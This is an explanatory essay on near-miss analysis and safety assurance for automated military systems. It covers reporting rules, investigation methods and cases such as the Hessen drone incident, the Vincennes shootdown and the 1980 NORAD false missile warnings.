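# Near-miss analysis and the safety assurance of automated and autonomous military systems

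## What a near miss is and what it can show about automated weapons

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but caused little or none. In late February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, which had just joined a European mission to protect merchant ships in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone that the ship's crew had tried and failed to identify. Both missed, and a US defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the drone carried on with its mission undamaged.

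Near-miss analysis means collecting near misses, working out why they happened and using the answers to prevent a later one from ending badly. Armed forces apply it to cranes, parachute drops and bird strikes as well as to weapons. For automated weapons, warning systems and uncrewed vehicles, it also helps in deciding whether a system is safe to field, because near misses are among the few kinds of evidence that come from actual operations.

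### Hazard, precursor, near miss and accident

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. The US Navy's instruction on naval aviation safety adds that the condition must be under human control, so a decision to fly through bad weather can count as a hazard but the weather itself cannot. In the Red Sea, the drone flew without the transponder signal that would have identified it to allied ships as friendly, according to Navy Times' *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (2024). Warship crews in the area were looking for hostile drones. The hazard existed for as long as the drone flew there without the signal, whether or not anyone fired. The near miss began when the Hessen launched missiles at the drone. If a missile had hit it, the event would have been an accident, which is an event that causes death, injury or serious damage. The US armed forces call this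 a "mishap".

A precursor is an earlier event or condition that shares causes with a later accident. A near miss is one kind of precursor, and a gap in training or a worn part can be another. Until the accident happens, nobody can be sure which of many small problems are precursors. One engagement can also produce both an accident and a near miss. The US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet in December 2024, and the Navy's summary, which SeaWaves published, also recorded the "near miss of another".

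Near-miss analysis assumes that near misses and accidents have the same causes. The Naval Safety Command teaches a version of this assumption, in which both mishaps and near misses usually have several causes and a mishap follows a series of latent failures, which are faults that go unnoticed until something triggers them. The assumption is reasonable but needs checking for each type of accident, since even a thousand reports of dropped tools would reveal very little about why a missile battery fires on friendly forces.

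A barrier is anything that can stop a hazardous event from ending in harm, such as an operator's veto or a software check. The Hessen's side had at least one barrier, because somebody asked nearby allies about the drone, but the ship still fired.

### Where the definitions part

The US Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) defines a near miss as an undesired event that "under slightly different circumstances" would have ended in personal harm, property damage or an unwanted loss of resources. *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near-Miss Reporting* (Nana, Schleeter and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation CNA for the same department, instead requires that the event had the potential for serious consequences to people or property but had "few, if any, consequences".

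The department's definition of a near miss depends on how close the harm came and includes events that could have caused only minor harm, such as a spanner landing beside a mechanic's foot. CNA's definition depends on how bad the harm could have been and allows for slight actual damage. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 375 Chapter 16* allows for none. If a fragment had scratched the Reaper's wing, the event could still be a near miss under CNA's definition, but the British text would class it as an "incident", its term for loss of or damage to property. Read literally, the US instruction would make it a mishap, though the lowest cost class starts at $20,000.

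The US definition of friendly fire is narrower than the everyday meaning because it requires that someone was killed or wounded, or that property was damaged. The Hessen's two missiles fell into the sea, so only the near-miss entry covers them, although press reports called the shots a friendly-fire incident. Anyone searching the records also needs to know that the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCO 5100.29C Volume 9* (2021), a manual shared with the Navy, files near misses under "hazard".

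Mishap reporting in the US Navy also excludes damage from enemy action, including damage from manoeuvres against a threat the crew only perceived, a Navy spokesperson explained in Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight*. So when a fighter went overboard from the carrier Harry S. Truman as the ship turned hard to evade a Houthi missile, the Navy counted it as a combat loss. The exemption does not cover suspected friendly fire, so mishap reports can still help in studying misidentification.

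A harder disagreement is whether an event counts as a near miss when a safety barrier works. Suppose a computer classifies an airliner as a hostile missile, and the operator stops the engagement. On the US definition this looks like a near miss, because with a tired operator or ten seconds less, the airliner would have been shot down. A designer can reply that the operator is there to refuse such engagements, so the system was working normally. Counting every veto as a near miss will make a weapon that consults its operator about everything look dangerous, but if no vetoes count, the computer can misclassify airliners for years without a near miss being recorded.

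It is more defensible to classify a veto by what would have happened if the operator had done nothing. If the weapon holds fire until it has permission, a veto is routine, although the wrong proposal should still be logged as a machine error. If the weapon fires by default, the operator was nearly the last barrier left, and the veto should count as a near miss.

A related problem is that none of these definitions covers why harm was avoided, which may have been luck. The Hessen's missiles missed because of "a technical defect", according to a Der Spiegel report cited in DW's *German navy almost shot down US drone over Red Sea* (2024). If that is right, a second fault cancelled out the first, and no barrier helped prevent the harm. By contrast, when two crewed US warships, the Harpers Ferry and the Momsen, nearly collided in San Diego Bay in November 2022, they manoeuvred past each other safely,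 according to Naval Surface Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Preliminary Inquiry into the Near-Miss Collision* (2023). A form that records only damage would have the same entry for both events.

The errors that led to a near miss deserve the same investigation whether a barrier or luck prevented the harm. The difference matters when someone uses the records to claim that a system is safe, because an escape through a working barrier is some evidence that the barrier works, while an escape through luck is evidence that the barriers in place did not work. The record therefore needs an entry for what stopped the harm. Whoever fills in the first report seldom knows this, so investigators may have to add it later.

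### Who controls an engagement

How far the effects of a machine's error spread depends on what the people around it can do. Under manual control, a person carries out each step, and machines at most supply information. Under supervisory control, the machine acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. An autonomous system selects and carries out actions without human direction during the task. "Automated system" is a looser term for a machine that performs set functions while people direct or supervise it.

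Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes three modes of operation by what happens when the machine completes a task. In semi-autonomous operation, it stops and waits for approval, with the human "in the loop". In supervised operation, it continues unless someone halts it, with the human "on the loop". In fully autonomous operation, the human is "out of the loop" and cannot observe a failure and correct it in time.

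US policy also sorts weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less by how sophisticated the technology is, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers semi-autonomous as well as autonomous weapons. As Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the directive contains no rule that a human must be in the loop, although officials often cite one. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people outside the directive's own usage routinely confuse the categories. The official wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

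An engagement by Patriot, a US Army missile system used against aircraft and ballistic missiles, illustrates the differences. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two modes, semi-automatic and automatic, that share most of the engagement sequence in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017).

The radar first detects an object, and the computer opens a track, its record of that object's position, motion and assigned identity. Classification determines what the object is, for instance an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and identification determines whose it is. One aid to identification is identification friend or foe (IFF), radio equipment that queries an aircraft and marks it as friendly if it answers correctly. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, since a friendly aircraft may have its transponder off. People therefore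 also use information the radar cannot supply, such as reports from other units, and apply the rules of engagement, the orders on when a crew may fire. The decision to fire follows, and an operator can still abort the missile for a short time after launch.

| Step | What the machine does | Where a person can intervene | If nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds an object and opens a track | Compare the track with outside information | The track stands |
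| Classification | Assigns a type | Query the system about the type it has assigned | The type stands |
| Identification | Sends an IFF query and assigns an identity | Ask other units; apply the rules of engagement | The identity stands |
| Decision to fire, semi-automatic mode | Waits for permission | Authorise or refuse | No launch |
| Decision to fire, automatic mode | Proceeds towards launch | Halt the engagement | Launch |
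| Missile in flight | Guides the missile to the target | Abort the missile | The missile flies on |

Under fully manual control, a person would classify and identify, and nothing would move forward without them. In a fully autonomous weapon, the third column would be empty from activation onwards. Patriot's automatic mode is supervisory control. The Army used it because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to approve each step.

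The table lists what an operator may do, but operators cannot always do it in practice. Hawley complains that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-none, with few points at which a crew can influence the engagement logic while it runs. He also argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. A veto is a weak barrier if the crew lacks the time or knowledge to use it.

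Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do between the moment it starts to fail and the moment a person corrects it. That harm depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the interval lasts. A weapon that waits for approval can stop after one bad proposal. In Scharre's extreme case, an autonomous weapon engages the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type may share the fault. Designers can estimate the interval in advance, but after a near miss with good recordings, an analyst can measure it by counting the seconds from the wrong classification to the first sign that somebody doubted it.

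### Safety assurance and what testing leaves out

Safety assurance means building justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers often set out the grounds for that confidence in a structured argument called a safety case. The use and environment are essential parts of the claim. Patriot's automatic engagement logic came from Safeguard, a system meant to counter the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hawley considers that level of automation reasonable in that setting. At lower altitudes, among many aircraft and ambiguous tracks, the same kind of logic proved brittle, his term for a machine that cannot reliably handle unusual situations.

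Testing supplies much of the evidence for assurance, but trials can miss rare errors. If a weapon misclassifies one in every thousand friendly aircraft it meets, a trial with a hundred friendly aircraft has about a 90 per cent chance of ending without an error. Larger trials help with errors of a known kind, but Scharre objects that a complex system can interact with its surroundings in more ways than any test programme can try.

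Crews are also difficult to reproduce in a trial. An Army general described the Patriot operator's problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", whereas people in a trial usually know that targets are coming. They may also be better prepared than later crews. Hawley recalls that the Army reduced both the experience and the training of Patriot crews after the 1991 Gulf War. Results from the earlier crews would have been little help in predicting how the later ones would perform, even with identical equipment.

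Automated weapons can also fail because of the condition of the equipment or the behaviour of the enemy. The passage FAS reproduced from the 2012 edition of the US directive lists human error, failures in human-machine interaction, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure. A test team can cut a radio link or play the attacker, but it cannot play every attacker, and a real one has reason to look for conditions that the tests missed.

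Testing is still useful. According to Hawley, operational tests had revealed some of the problems that led to Patriot's fatal errors in 2003, but the Army did not act on them. The Pentagon now wants more evidence from the field. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that a letter on the Pentagon's new plan for buying autonomous systems promises that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems it expands and which it cuts. Performance could easily mean targets hit. Whether it also includes near misses, such as a missile missing a friendly drone by chance, will depend on what units record.

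A near miss can fill part of the gap because it comes from real use. The crew had their usual training and fatigue, and the equipment was in its ordinary condition for that day. The people involved are also alive to describe what they saw and believed, which an inquiry into a shoot-down may have to infer. In San Diego the Navy could compare the accounts of those involved with recordings from harbour cameras and the ships' navigation systems. Fright can distort memory, and people with careers to protect may choose their words, so it matters that the recordings and the accounts can be checked against each other.

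A single near miss can refute a claim that crews will always recognise an allied drone and show how they failed, but it cannot establish how often they fail or that a repair has worked. A near miss also enters the record only if somebody recognises it as one. A German defence ministry spokesman said that it became clear only in hindsight that the Hessen's target was not hostile. Without that later discovery, the ship's log would have recorded a failed attempt to shoot down an enemy drone with two missiles.

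## How armed forces report near misses

Suppose an air defence operator on a US warship sees the combat system label a friendly helicopter as a hostile missile. She refuses to fire, and the helicopter flies on. Only the system program office, which manages the weapon's development and upkeep, can correct the software. It will learn of the error only if her report reaches it through her service's safety centre.

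### Accident classes and the damage threshold

The Department of Defense instruction on mishaps, DoDI 6055.07, has a nine-step procedure for handling such events. The ship's safety staff would first determine whether the event caused unintended death, injury, illness or property damage. Here it caused none, so the procedure ends there. The instruction's only further advice is to "consider" treating the event as a near miss under the service's own guidance.

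If the ship had shot the helicopter down, the staff would then have assigned the accident a class, notified officials, investigated and distributed the lessons. The class depends on the worst injury or the total cost, whichever puts the accident in the more serious class.

| Class | Injury or illness | Cost of damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Death or permanent total disability | $2 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft |
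| B | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital | $500,000 to $2 million |
| C | At least one lost day of work | $50,000 to $500,000 |
| D | Other recordable injury or illness | $20,000 to $50,000 |

These limits come from the 2019 text. The Class A cost limit has since risen to $2.5 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*.

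The services need some threshold for full investigations, which take skilled people away from other work. But they classify accidents by the resulting injuries and costs, which may have little to do with how dangerous an event was. In February 2025 the carrier Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship near Port Said. Nobody was injured, but according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, Navy investigators concluded that an impact 100 feet further forward would probably have pierced a compartment where 120 sailors were asleep.

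Cost is also a poor guide to which losses of cheap drones need investigating. The loss of a crewed aircraft is always Class A, but no such rule covers drones that weigh less than 1,320 pounds. If a software fault causes a $15,000 drone to fly into a hillside, the loss falls below Class D, and the department-wide rules do not require a safety investigation, even if a much larger aircraft runs the same software.

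The threshold also determines whether the program office has to respond. When a system-related accident reaches Class A or B, the safety report must include the program office's analysis of the hazards that contributed to it and recommendations for equipment changes to reduce the risk. The program office has no such duty for the operator's near miss. Her service may pass the report on if someone decides it is worth sending.

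### Service databases and self-reports

In the U.S. Navy and Marine Corps, the operator would file a hazard report, which a 2014 Marine Corps chart requires for "any near miss". The report would go into Risk Management Information (RMI), a database that the Navy has expanded in stages since August 2020 to replace an older one. The Navy built RMI on the Air Force Safety Automated System, a foundation that four of the five services share.

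Records may not be comparable even when they share a common foundation. In 2018 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, recommended that the services' safety centres start collecting standardised data on aviation accidents. They had not done so despite three agreements, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the audit. The services' near-miss records were probably no more uniform than their accident records.

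Reporting speed also differs. The Navy's deadlines for a first report depend on the accident class, which a near miss does not have. Leavitt (2018) told a House committee that the deadline was four hours for Class A and B accidents and 24 hours for Class C. The Navy's safety centre then updated a central Pentagon database with Class A data at least once a week.

The U.S. Air Force classifies events with "high accident potential" as Class E. Below that level, its Airman Safety Action Program (ASAP) collects voluntary reports from crews about errors and threats. *HOW DO I GET ASAP?*, an archived leaflet, describes the program. In Air Mobility Command, which flies transport and tanker aircraft, a committee reviews every ASAP report and recommends action, according to an Air Force supplement for that command. The Department of Defense (2017) orders the services to protect participants in such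 programmes from reprisal.

The same instruction covers the routine analysis of flight recordings, which can reveal events that no crew member reported. These programmes serve aviation, but an air defence equivalent could search recorded engagements for friendly aircraft that the system had classified as hostile, including those whose labels an operator corrected without telling anyone.

In British military aviation, personnel file a Defence Air Safety Occurrence Report (DASOR) under rules set by the Military Aviation Authority. The report covers errors and technical faults as well as crashes, so a crew can file one even when there was no damage. The American procedure begins with events that caused damage and leaves near misses to each service, whereas the British one uses the same system for both.

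For workplace safety, the UK Ministry of Defence also uses the civilian category of "dangerous occurrences", a list of specific events that an employer must report even if nobody is hurt. A list leaves less to the judgement of a tired or embarrassed crew. The US Pacific Fleet's surface force adopted such a list in September 2017, after two of its destroyers had deadly collisions, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Pacific Fleet Orders More Near-Miss Reporting* (2017). A list for air defence could include every friendly or civilian aircraft that a system identified as hostile, whether or not anyone fired.

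### The CNA study

The most direct examination of these arrangements is CNA's October 2025 study. The Pentagon's office for force safety and occupational health commissioned it to support two bodies that oversee safety across the services. The office asked Nana, Schleeter and colleagues to examine how the department manages near-miss data, find out how companies and other government bodies do so, and recommend improvements to training, databases and analysis.

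The researchers sorted and compared the data fields that the department, the individual services and outside organisations use for near misses. They also spoke with 13 experts from outside the department, who came from health care and social assistance, retail, transport and warehousing, food services, and construction.

The six experts interviewed inside the services knew six reporting systems between them: the Army's general safety database, the Navy's bird-strike and hazard reports, the Army's records of parachute-drop malfunctions, the Navy's crane database, the Air Force's general safety database and ASAP. None of these systems specialises in air defence or weapon software, though the general databases could hold a report about a missile battery.

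Nana and colleagues list several promising practices, including giving feedback to people who report, using shared definitions and having leaders review the results. They also list setting priorities by how severe the outcome could have been. This may be the most valuable change for automated weapons, because a refused engagement against a friendly helicopter would then rank near a shoot-down instead of near a dropped spanner. The list also includes language models, which could help sort large numbers of written accounts, and sensors, which can record events that nobody noticed.

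The study is better evidence of what experienced safety staff favour than of what prevents accidents. Its nineteen experts can describe the practices their organisations use, but showing that a practice works would require comparing accident rates before and after its introduction. The outside industries also lack some of the military's difficulties, such as the risk that publishing near misses will help an enemy.

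### Protected testimony and command investigations

When an event counts as an accident, two investigations may follow. A safety investigation aims only to prevent a recurrence. A legal investigation, which in the Navy and Marine Corps often takes the form of a command investigation, gathers evidence for disciplinary action, lawsuits and public release. The Marine Corps runs the two in parallel, according to Semper Admin Portal's *DODI 6055.07*. The Department of Defense requires both after friendly fire. It also bars safety investigators from conducting the legal investigation of the same accident.

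Safety investigators can promise a witness confidentiality. They must make the promise explicitly and document it, and they may offer it only where they need it to get frank answers. The department may not then release the statement under freedom of information law or use it to discipline the witness. An operator who approved a machine's recommendation without reading it can therefore admit this to a safety investigator. The promise does not cover the same admission to a command investigator, so she has good reason to say less in that interview.

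The instruction's stated reason for this protection is the need to establish causes quickly and accurately. That is plausible, but the instruction includes no measure of how much more openly witnesses speak when they are protected.

Outsiders learn little because the protection also covers the investigators' analysis, findings and recommendations. A service's safety centre can release a report after removing everything that identifies the accident or the witnesses, but not if the accident is so well known that readers would still recognise it. Findings can become available after 30 years. The Naval Safety Command's public reading room has a section for redacted safety investigation reports, but it lists none.

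The public therefore depends mostly on command investigations, such as the one that judged the Gettysburg captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". These can be detailed and candid about failures, but witnesses know that the Navy may use their statements against them and that careers can end quickly. For example, the Navy relieved the Truman's captain shortly after the collision near Port Said, according to Military Times' *Navy releases catastrophic findings involving USS Harry S Truman* (2025).

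This arrangement does not cover near misses well. The instruction gives investigators standing permission to promise confidentiality after aviation accidents, friendly fire and accidents involving complex systems, and all of these categories assume that harm occurred. An operator who stops a mistaken engagement may therefore have less protection than one who lets the missile launch, unless her service's own rules or its secretary extend confidentiality to near misses.

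### Why near misses go unreported

Nobody knows how many near misses go unreported, but the reasons people don't report them are better known. The Railway Association of Canada's *Shared Lessons about Near Miss Reporting Across Industries* (2023) lists blame, workplace sub-cultures, forms that are hard to use and a lack of anonymity. Focus groups of Canadian railway staff asked for training in what a near miss is and how to report one, and for more feedback after reporting. Some people also don't report a near miss because they see it as a success.

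The US services have similar problems. The Naval Safety Command reported that users of RMI complained about a lack of training, and that the admiral in charge called this training one of the most critical items his staff were working on. The command has since tried to make reporting simpler. *SAFEREP Reporting* (Pendergast, 2025) advertises web and app tools for reporting near misses and hazards.

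In an article in Army Aviation, the Army's safety chief described near misses that were inches or seconds away from Class A accidents and called for reporting without punishment. The safety chief also asked aviation commanders to share flight recorder data from less serious accidents, in Classes B to E. This data is useful because it does not depend on anyone's willingness to admit a mistake.

Combat makes reporting harder. A crew that has just refused to fire on a wrongly classified aircraft may have to deal with another track within a minute. By the end of the watch, they may not remember which mode the system was in.

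Classification limits who can learn from the reports that do exist. A good account of how a weapon misidentifies friendly aircraft could show an enemy how to exploit the error, so a service has a legitimate reason to keep the account secret. But secrecy may also keep it from allied pilots who fly near the weapon. The department requires a security review even before releasing an animation made only from flight recorder data.

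Contractors add a further obstacle, because the manufacturer may be the only organisation that can fully interpret a system's internal logs. DoDI 6055.07 requires a contractor to sign a non-disclosure agreement to receive information from a safety investigation, and only staff who directly support the investigation may see confidential witness statements. The contract largely determines what the company must disclose in return. As a result, engineers may learn that crews distrusted a display but not why, and investigators may hold recordings that they cannot fully decode.

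### What a report on an automated system should contain

Even a prompt and honest report is of limited use if it doesn't record what state the machine was in. The minimum data listed in DoDI 6055.07 are accident categories, such as "guided missiles", and codes for human error. For friendly fire, the first notification also includes the time, place, unit, casualties, causes and a description of the event. Neither list has a dedicated entry for most of what an analyst of automated systems would want to know.

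| Field | What it helps to establish | Nearest equivalent in DoDI 6055.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Which other units may have the same fault | None |
| Operating mode | Whether the weapon would have fired without approval | None |
| Machine recommendation | Whether the error began in the system or with the crew | The written description, if the author mentions it |
| Operator action | Whether the operator accepted, refused or corrected the recommendation | Human-error codes and the written description |
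| Known equipment faults | Whether the unit was already working around a defect | Causes; the program office's hazard analysis for Classes A and B |

Service forms may contain more. The department requires about 137 data elements, according to the U.S. Navy, and keeps the detailed list outside the instruction. Operators can also add any detail in a written description, but an analyst looking for every event involving one software version needs a field to search. A language model could search the descriptions instead, but it could not identify the version if nobody had recorded it.

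Human-error codes have a different weakness. They classify what people did wrong, so they suit a crew that fired on a friendly aircraft better than an operator who correctly refused to fire. If a form has no entry for a correct refusal, the database will contain operators' errors but few of the occasions when they caught an error by the machine.

The weapon system could fill in much of the form. Its computer already uses the current mode and the track's identity, and designers can have it save both, along with the software version and the time of each operator command. The operator would then have to add only what the logs don't contain, such as why she doubted that the helicopter was a missile.

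## Reconstructing the event and finding its causes

Suppose the safety staff have received the ship's logs and the operator's report about the friendly helicopter. An investigator has to establish the sequence of events before trying to explain it. If the sequence is wrong, the explanation will probably be wrong too, whatever method the investigator uses.

### Rebuilding the event

Investigators should first copy the logs, before anyone repairs, restarts or updates the equipment, because recordings are the easiest evidence to lose. Many systems overwrite their oldest data, and restarting a malfunctioning console may erase the state that caused the malfunction. To rerun the event, investigators also need the exact software and settings in use at the time, including the trained model if the system has one.

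Investigators have to correct for differences between the recording devices' clocks. Suppose the combat system labelled a helicopter a missile at 10:02:30, but the voice recording has the operator objecting to the label at 10:02:10, before it appeared. If the voice recorder's clock is 35 seconds behind, she spoke at 10:02:45, fifteen seconds after the label appeared. In an automatic mode, those fifteen seconds might have been long enough for a launch. Investigators can measure the difference between the clocks using an alarm or radio call that both devices recorded.

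Investigators also have to reconstruct what each display showed, which may be much less than the computer held. Two operators can look at the same airspace with different ranges, filters and selected tracks. A printout of all the computer's data on the helicopter is useful, but nobody on the ship saw the data in that form.

Crew members should give their accounts separately, before they watch the recordings or discuss the event. People who compare memories tend to end up with the same one, so five matching statements may then be little more useful as evidence than one. The investigator can play the recordings afterwards and ask about any discrepancies. A discrepancy may show that a crew member's understanding of the situation had diverged from the machine's data, and doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is lying.

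Finally, the investigator feeds the recorded inputs into an isolated copy of the system. If the copy makes the same error, the investigator can run it again with one condition changed, since changing two at once would leave it unclear which one mattered. For example, the software might label the helicopter correctly once its IFF reply is restored. That would show that the missing reply was necessary for this error, but not that it was enough to cause it, since many aircraft fail to reply and the software doesn't label them as missiles.

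Replaying an event works better for software than for people. A new crew in a simulator expects trouble, as crews in trials do, and the original crew already knows what will happen.

### The Vincennes and hindsight

The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 shows how far people's reports can depart from recordings. On 3 July, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Members of the ship's crew had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might, but recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that it was climbing. Without the recordings, the Navy's investigators would have had to rely on witnesses who agreed that the aircraft had descended.

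The recordings showed what the airliner did, but not why people believed otherwise. The Navy's investigators pointed to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, which led the crew to fit new information to what they already believed. The equipment may also have contributed. Aegis displayed altitude as a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare successive readings. The airliner's track number also changed during the engagement. One proposed explanation is that someone looked up the old number, which by then belonged to a US aircraft that was descending far from the ship.

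These explanations call for different repairs. If the cause was stress, the Navy needed better training; if it was a misleading display, an arrow showing the altitude trend; and if it was a reused track number, a change to the software. *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, includes the Vincennes among its four cases. It argues that operators usually get to comment on military software only late in development, when basic design choices are too expensive to change. An investigation that looks no further back than the day of the accident will miss those choices.

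Hindsight bias can make the crew's mistake seem obvious to someone reviewing the Vincennes recordings. It is the tendency, after learning the outcome of an event, to think it was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and estimate how likely each possible ending had been. Readers who already knew the ending gave it a higher probability than readers who did not, and they were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them.

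An investigator who knows that the target was an airliner is in the same position as Fischhoff's informed readers. The clues that pointed to an airliner seem more obvious than the dozens that pointed elsewhere. The investigator can partly correct for this by stopping the reconstruction at each decision and listing only what the person making it could see and hear by then. The investigator can then ask whether another competent crew might have done the same with that information.

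The Vincennes case also shows the limits of this remedy. A list of what the crew could see would include the correct altitude, because it was available on the consoles. The investigator also needs a list of what the crew noticed and said, and has to explain the differences between the two lists.

Hindsight can make people involved in a near miss look better than they deserve. Because the helicopter flew on, the operator's refusal to fire looks like good judgement, but she may have been reaching for the firing key when a colleague spoke up. A reconstruction that pauses at each decision also guards against this mistake.

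### Chains, cheese and categories

Once investigators have established the sequence of events, they choose a method for explaining it. Four methods are common, and they differ in what the analyst has to supply.

| Method | What the analyst puts in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of events | A timeline | A sequence of causes, often ending in one "root cause" |
| Swiss cheese model | The barriers and the weaknesses in each | An account of which barriers failed and which one held |
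| HFACS | The findings of an investigation | Standard codes that analysts can count across many events |
| CAST | A timeline, plus who controlled what and with what information | An explanation for each level of control, with recommended changes |

A chain of events is the simplest causal account to build. The operator had to intervene because the label was wrong, the label was wrong because the helicopter did not answer the IFF query, and it did not answer because its transponder was off. The analyst could stop at the pilot who left it off or continue to whoever wrote the pilot's checklist. The method does not specify where to stop, and people tend to stop at an operator or a broken part. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* call this "root cause seduction". According to the notes, it gives an illusion of control while the process that produced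 the symptoms continues.

In the Swiss cheese model, proposed by the British psychologist James Reason, each barrier is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by the people on the spot, and others are older faults in design, training or management. The model suits near misses because it directs attention to the barrier that held. But it also encourages people to think of the barriers as independent. If the operator's only information comes from the computer that assigned the wrong label, the same fault may weaken both the computer and the operator as barriers.

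The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns Reason's idea into a list of categories. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for US naval aviation, and the human-error codes in the Department of Defense's accident records come from the department's own version. The codes cover four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that made them likely, supervision, and the organisation. Misreading a display would go in the first level and fatigue in the second.

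HFACS is useful when a service has hundreds of reports and wants to know whether a factor such as fatigue is becoming more common. It is less useful for explaining why a computer mislabelled a helicopter, because its categories mostly describe people and the organisations around them.

### CAST and the Black Hawk shootdown

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. She argues in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems* that the most effective accident models go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including social and organisational ones. CAST treats safety as a control problem. A controller can be a person, software or an organisation. It receives feedback and gives instructions based on a process model, which is its representation of the situation. The analyst asks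 why each level of control failed to prevent the event, even if no part broke.

Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* applies this approach to an accident in April 1994, when two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones, and Leveson's analysis concentrates on why nobody corrected them. The fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before other coalition aircraft entered, so the pilots did not expect to find any there. The helicopters were using a radio frequency and one IFF code meant for flights outside the zone. Controllers on a radar aircraft had information about both flights but did not think they were responsible for controlling the helicopters. Each controller lacked information that somebody else could have supplied, and disciplining the pilots would not have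 fixed that.

Leveson's handbook for CAST describes five steps: gather the facts, draw the control structure, examine each controller, look for weaknesses across the whole structure, and recommend changes. Official inquiries into false missile warnings in 1980 predate the method, but their findings contain most of the information it requires.

### The false warnings of June 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organisation, collects data from warning satellites and radars. In 1980 it passed its analysis to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the post of Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber and land-based missile forces. On 3 and 6 June that year, false warnings of a missile attack appeared at these posts.

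Nobody was hurt and no bomber took off, so the events were near misses at most. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. GAO told a House committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the outcome could have been worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The senators described what happened, while Sagan considered slightly different circumstances, as the Pentagon's definition of a near miss requires.

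**Gathering the facts.** In CAST, the analyst starts with the hazard and the safety constraint, which is the rule that should have controlled it. Here the hazard was that US forces would act on a false report of an attack. The safety constraint might be that no command post should receive a message that looks like an attack warning unless a sensor has detected something.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) contains a timeline assembled from declassified records. At about 2:25 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes of the first warning, the duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down, but then the display showed 2,020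 intercontinental missiles.

At 2:37 the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. The duty officer convened a conference of the command posts and, ten minutes later, raised it to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior officers and triggers protective measures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as one of these measures. Strategic Air Command ended its alert at 2:58, 33 minutes after the first false reading.

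NORAD then tried to reproduce the fault by putting its computers back into the configuration of 3 June. On 6 June the false numbers returned. Because the equipment was still connected to the other command posts, the replay caused another false alert, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

The surviving accounts conflict in places. Hart and Goldwater put the first false reading on 6 June at 38 minutes past the hour, but *3/6 June False Indications*, a talking paper by NORAD staff, puts it at 49 minutes past. A difference in time zones cannot explain the eleven-minute gap.

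A more important conflict is over when the Pacific aircraft took off on 3 June. In the senators' account, it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. In the timeline based on NORAD's paper, it took off three minutes before NORAD's formal "no", although NORAD had already assessed the data as false 14 minutes before that answer. The command posts needed a reliable way to cancel a launch in progress if the senators were right, but a faster formal answer if NORAD's times were right. An investigator would have to resolve this conflict before recommending either change.

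The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who instructs whom and what information comes back. The satellites and the newer radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts. Data from the other sensors went only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. The duty controller at Strategic Air Command therefore had two sources of warning of a submarine attack, one direct and one from NORAD. On 3 June only the display from NORAD showed missiles.

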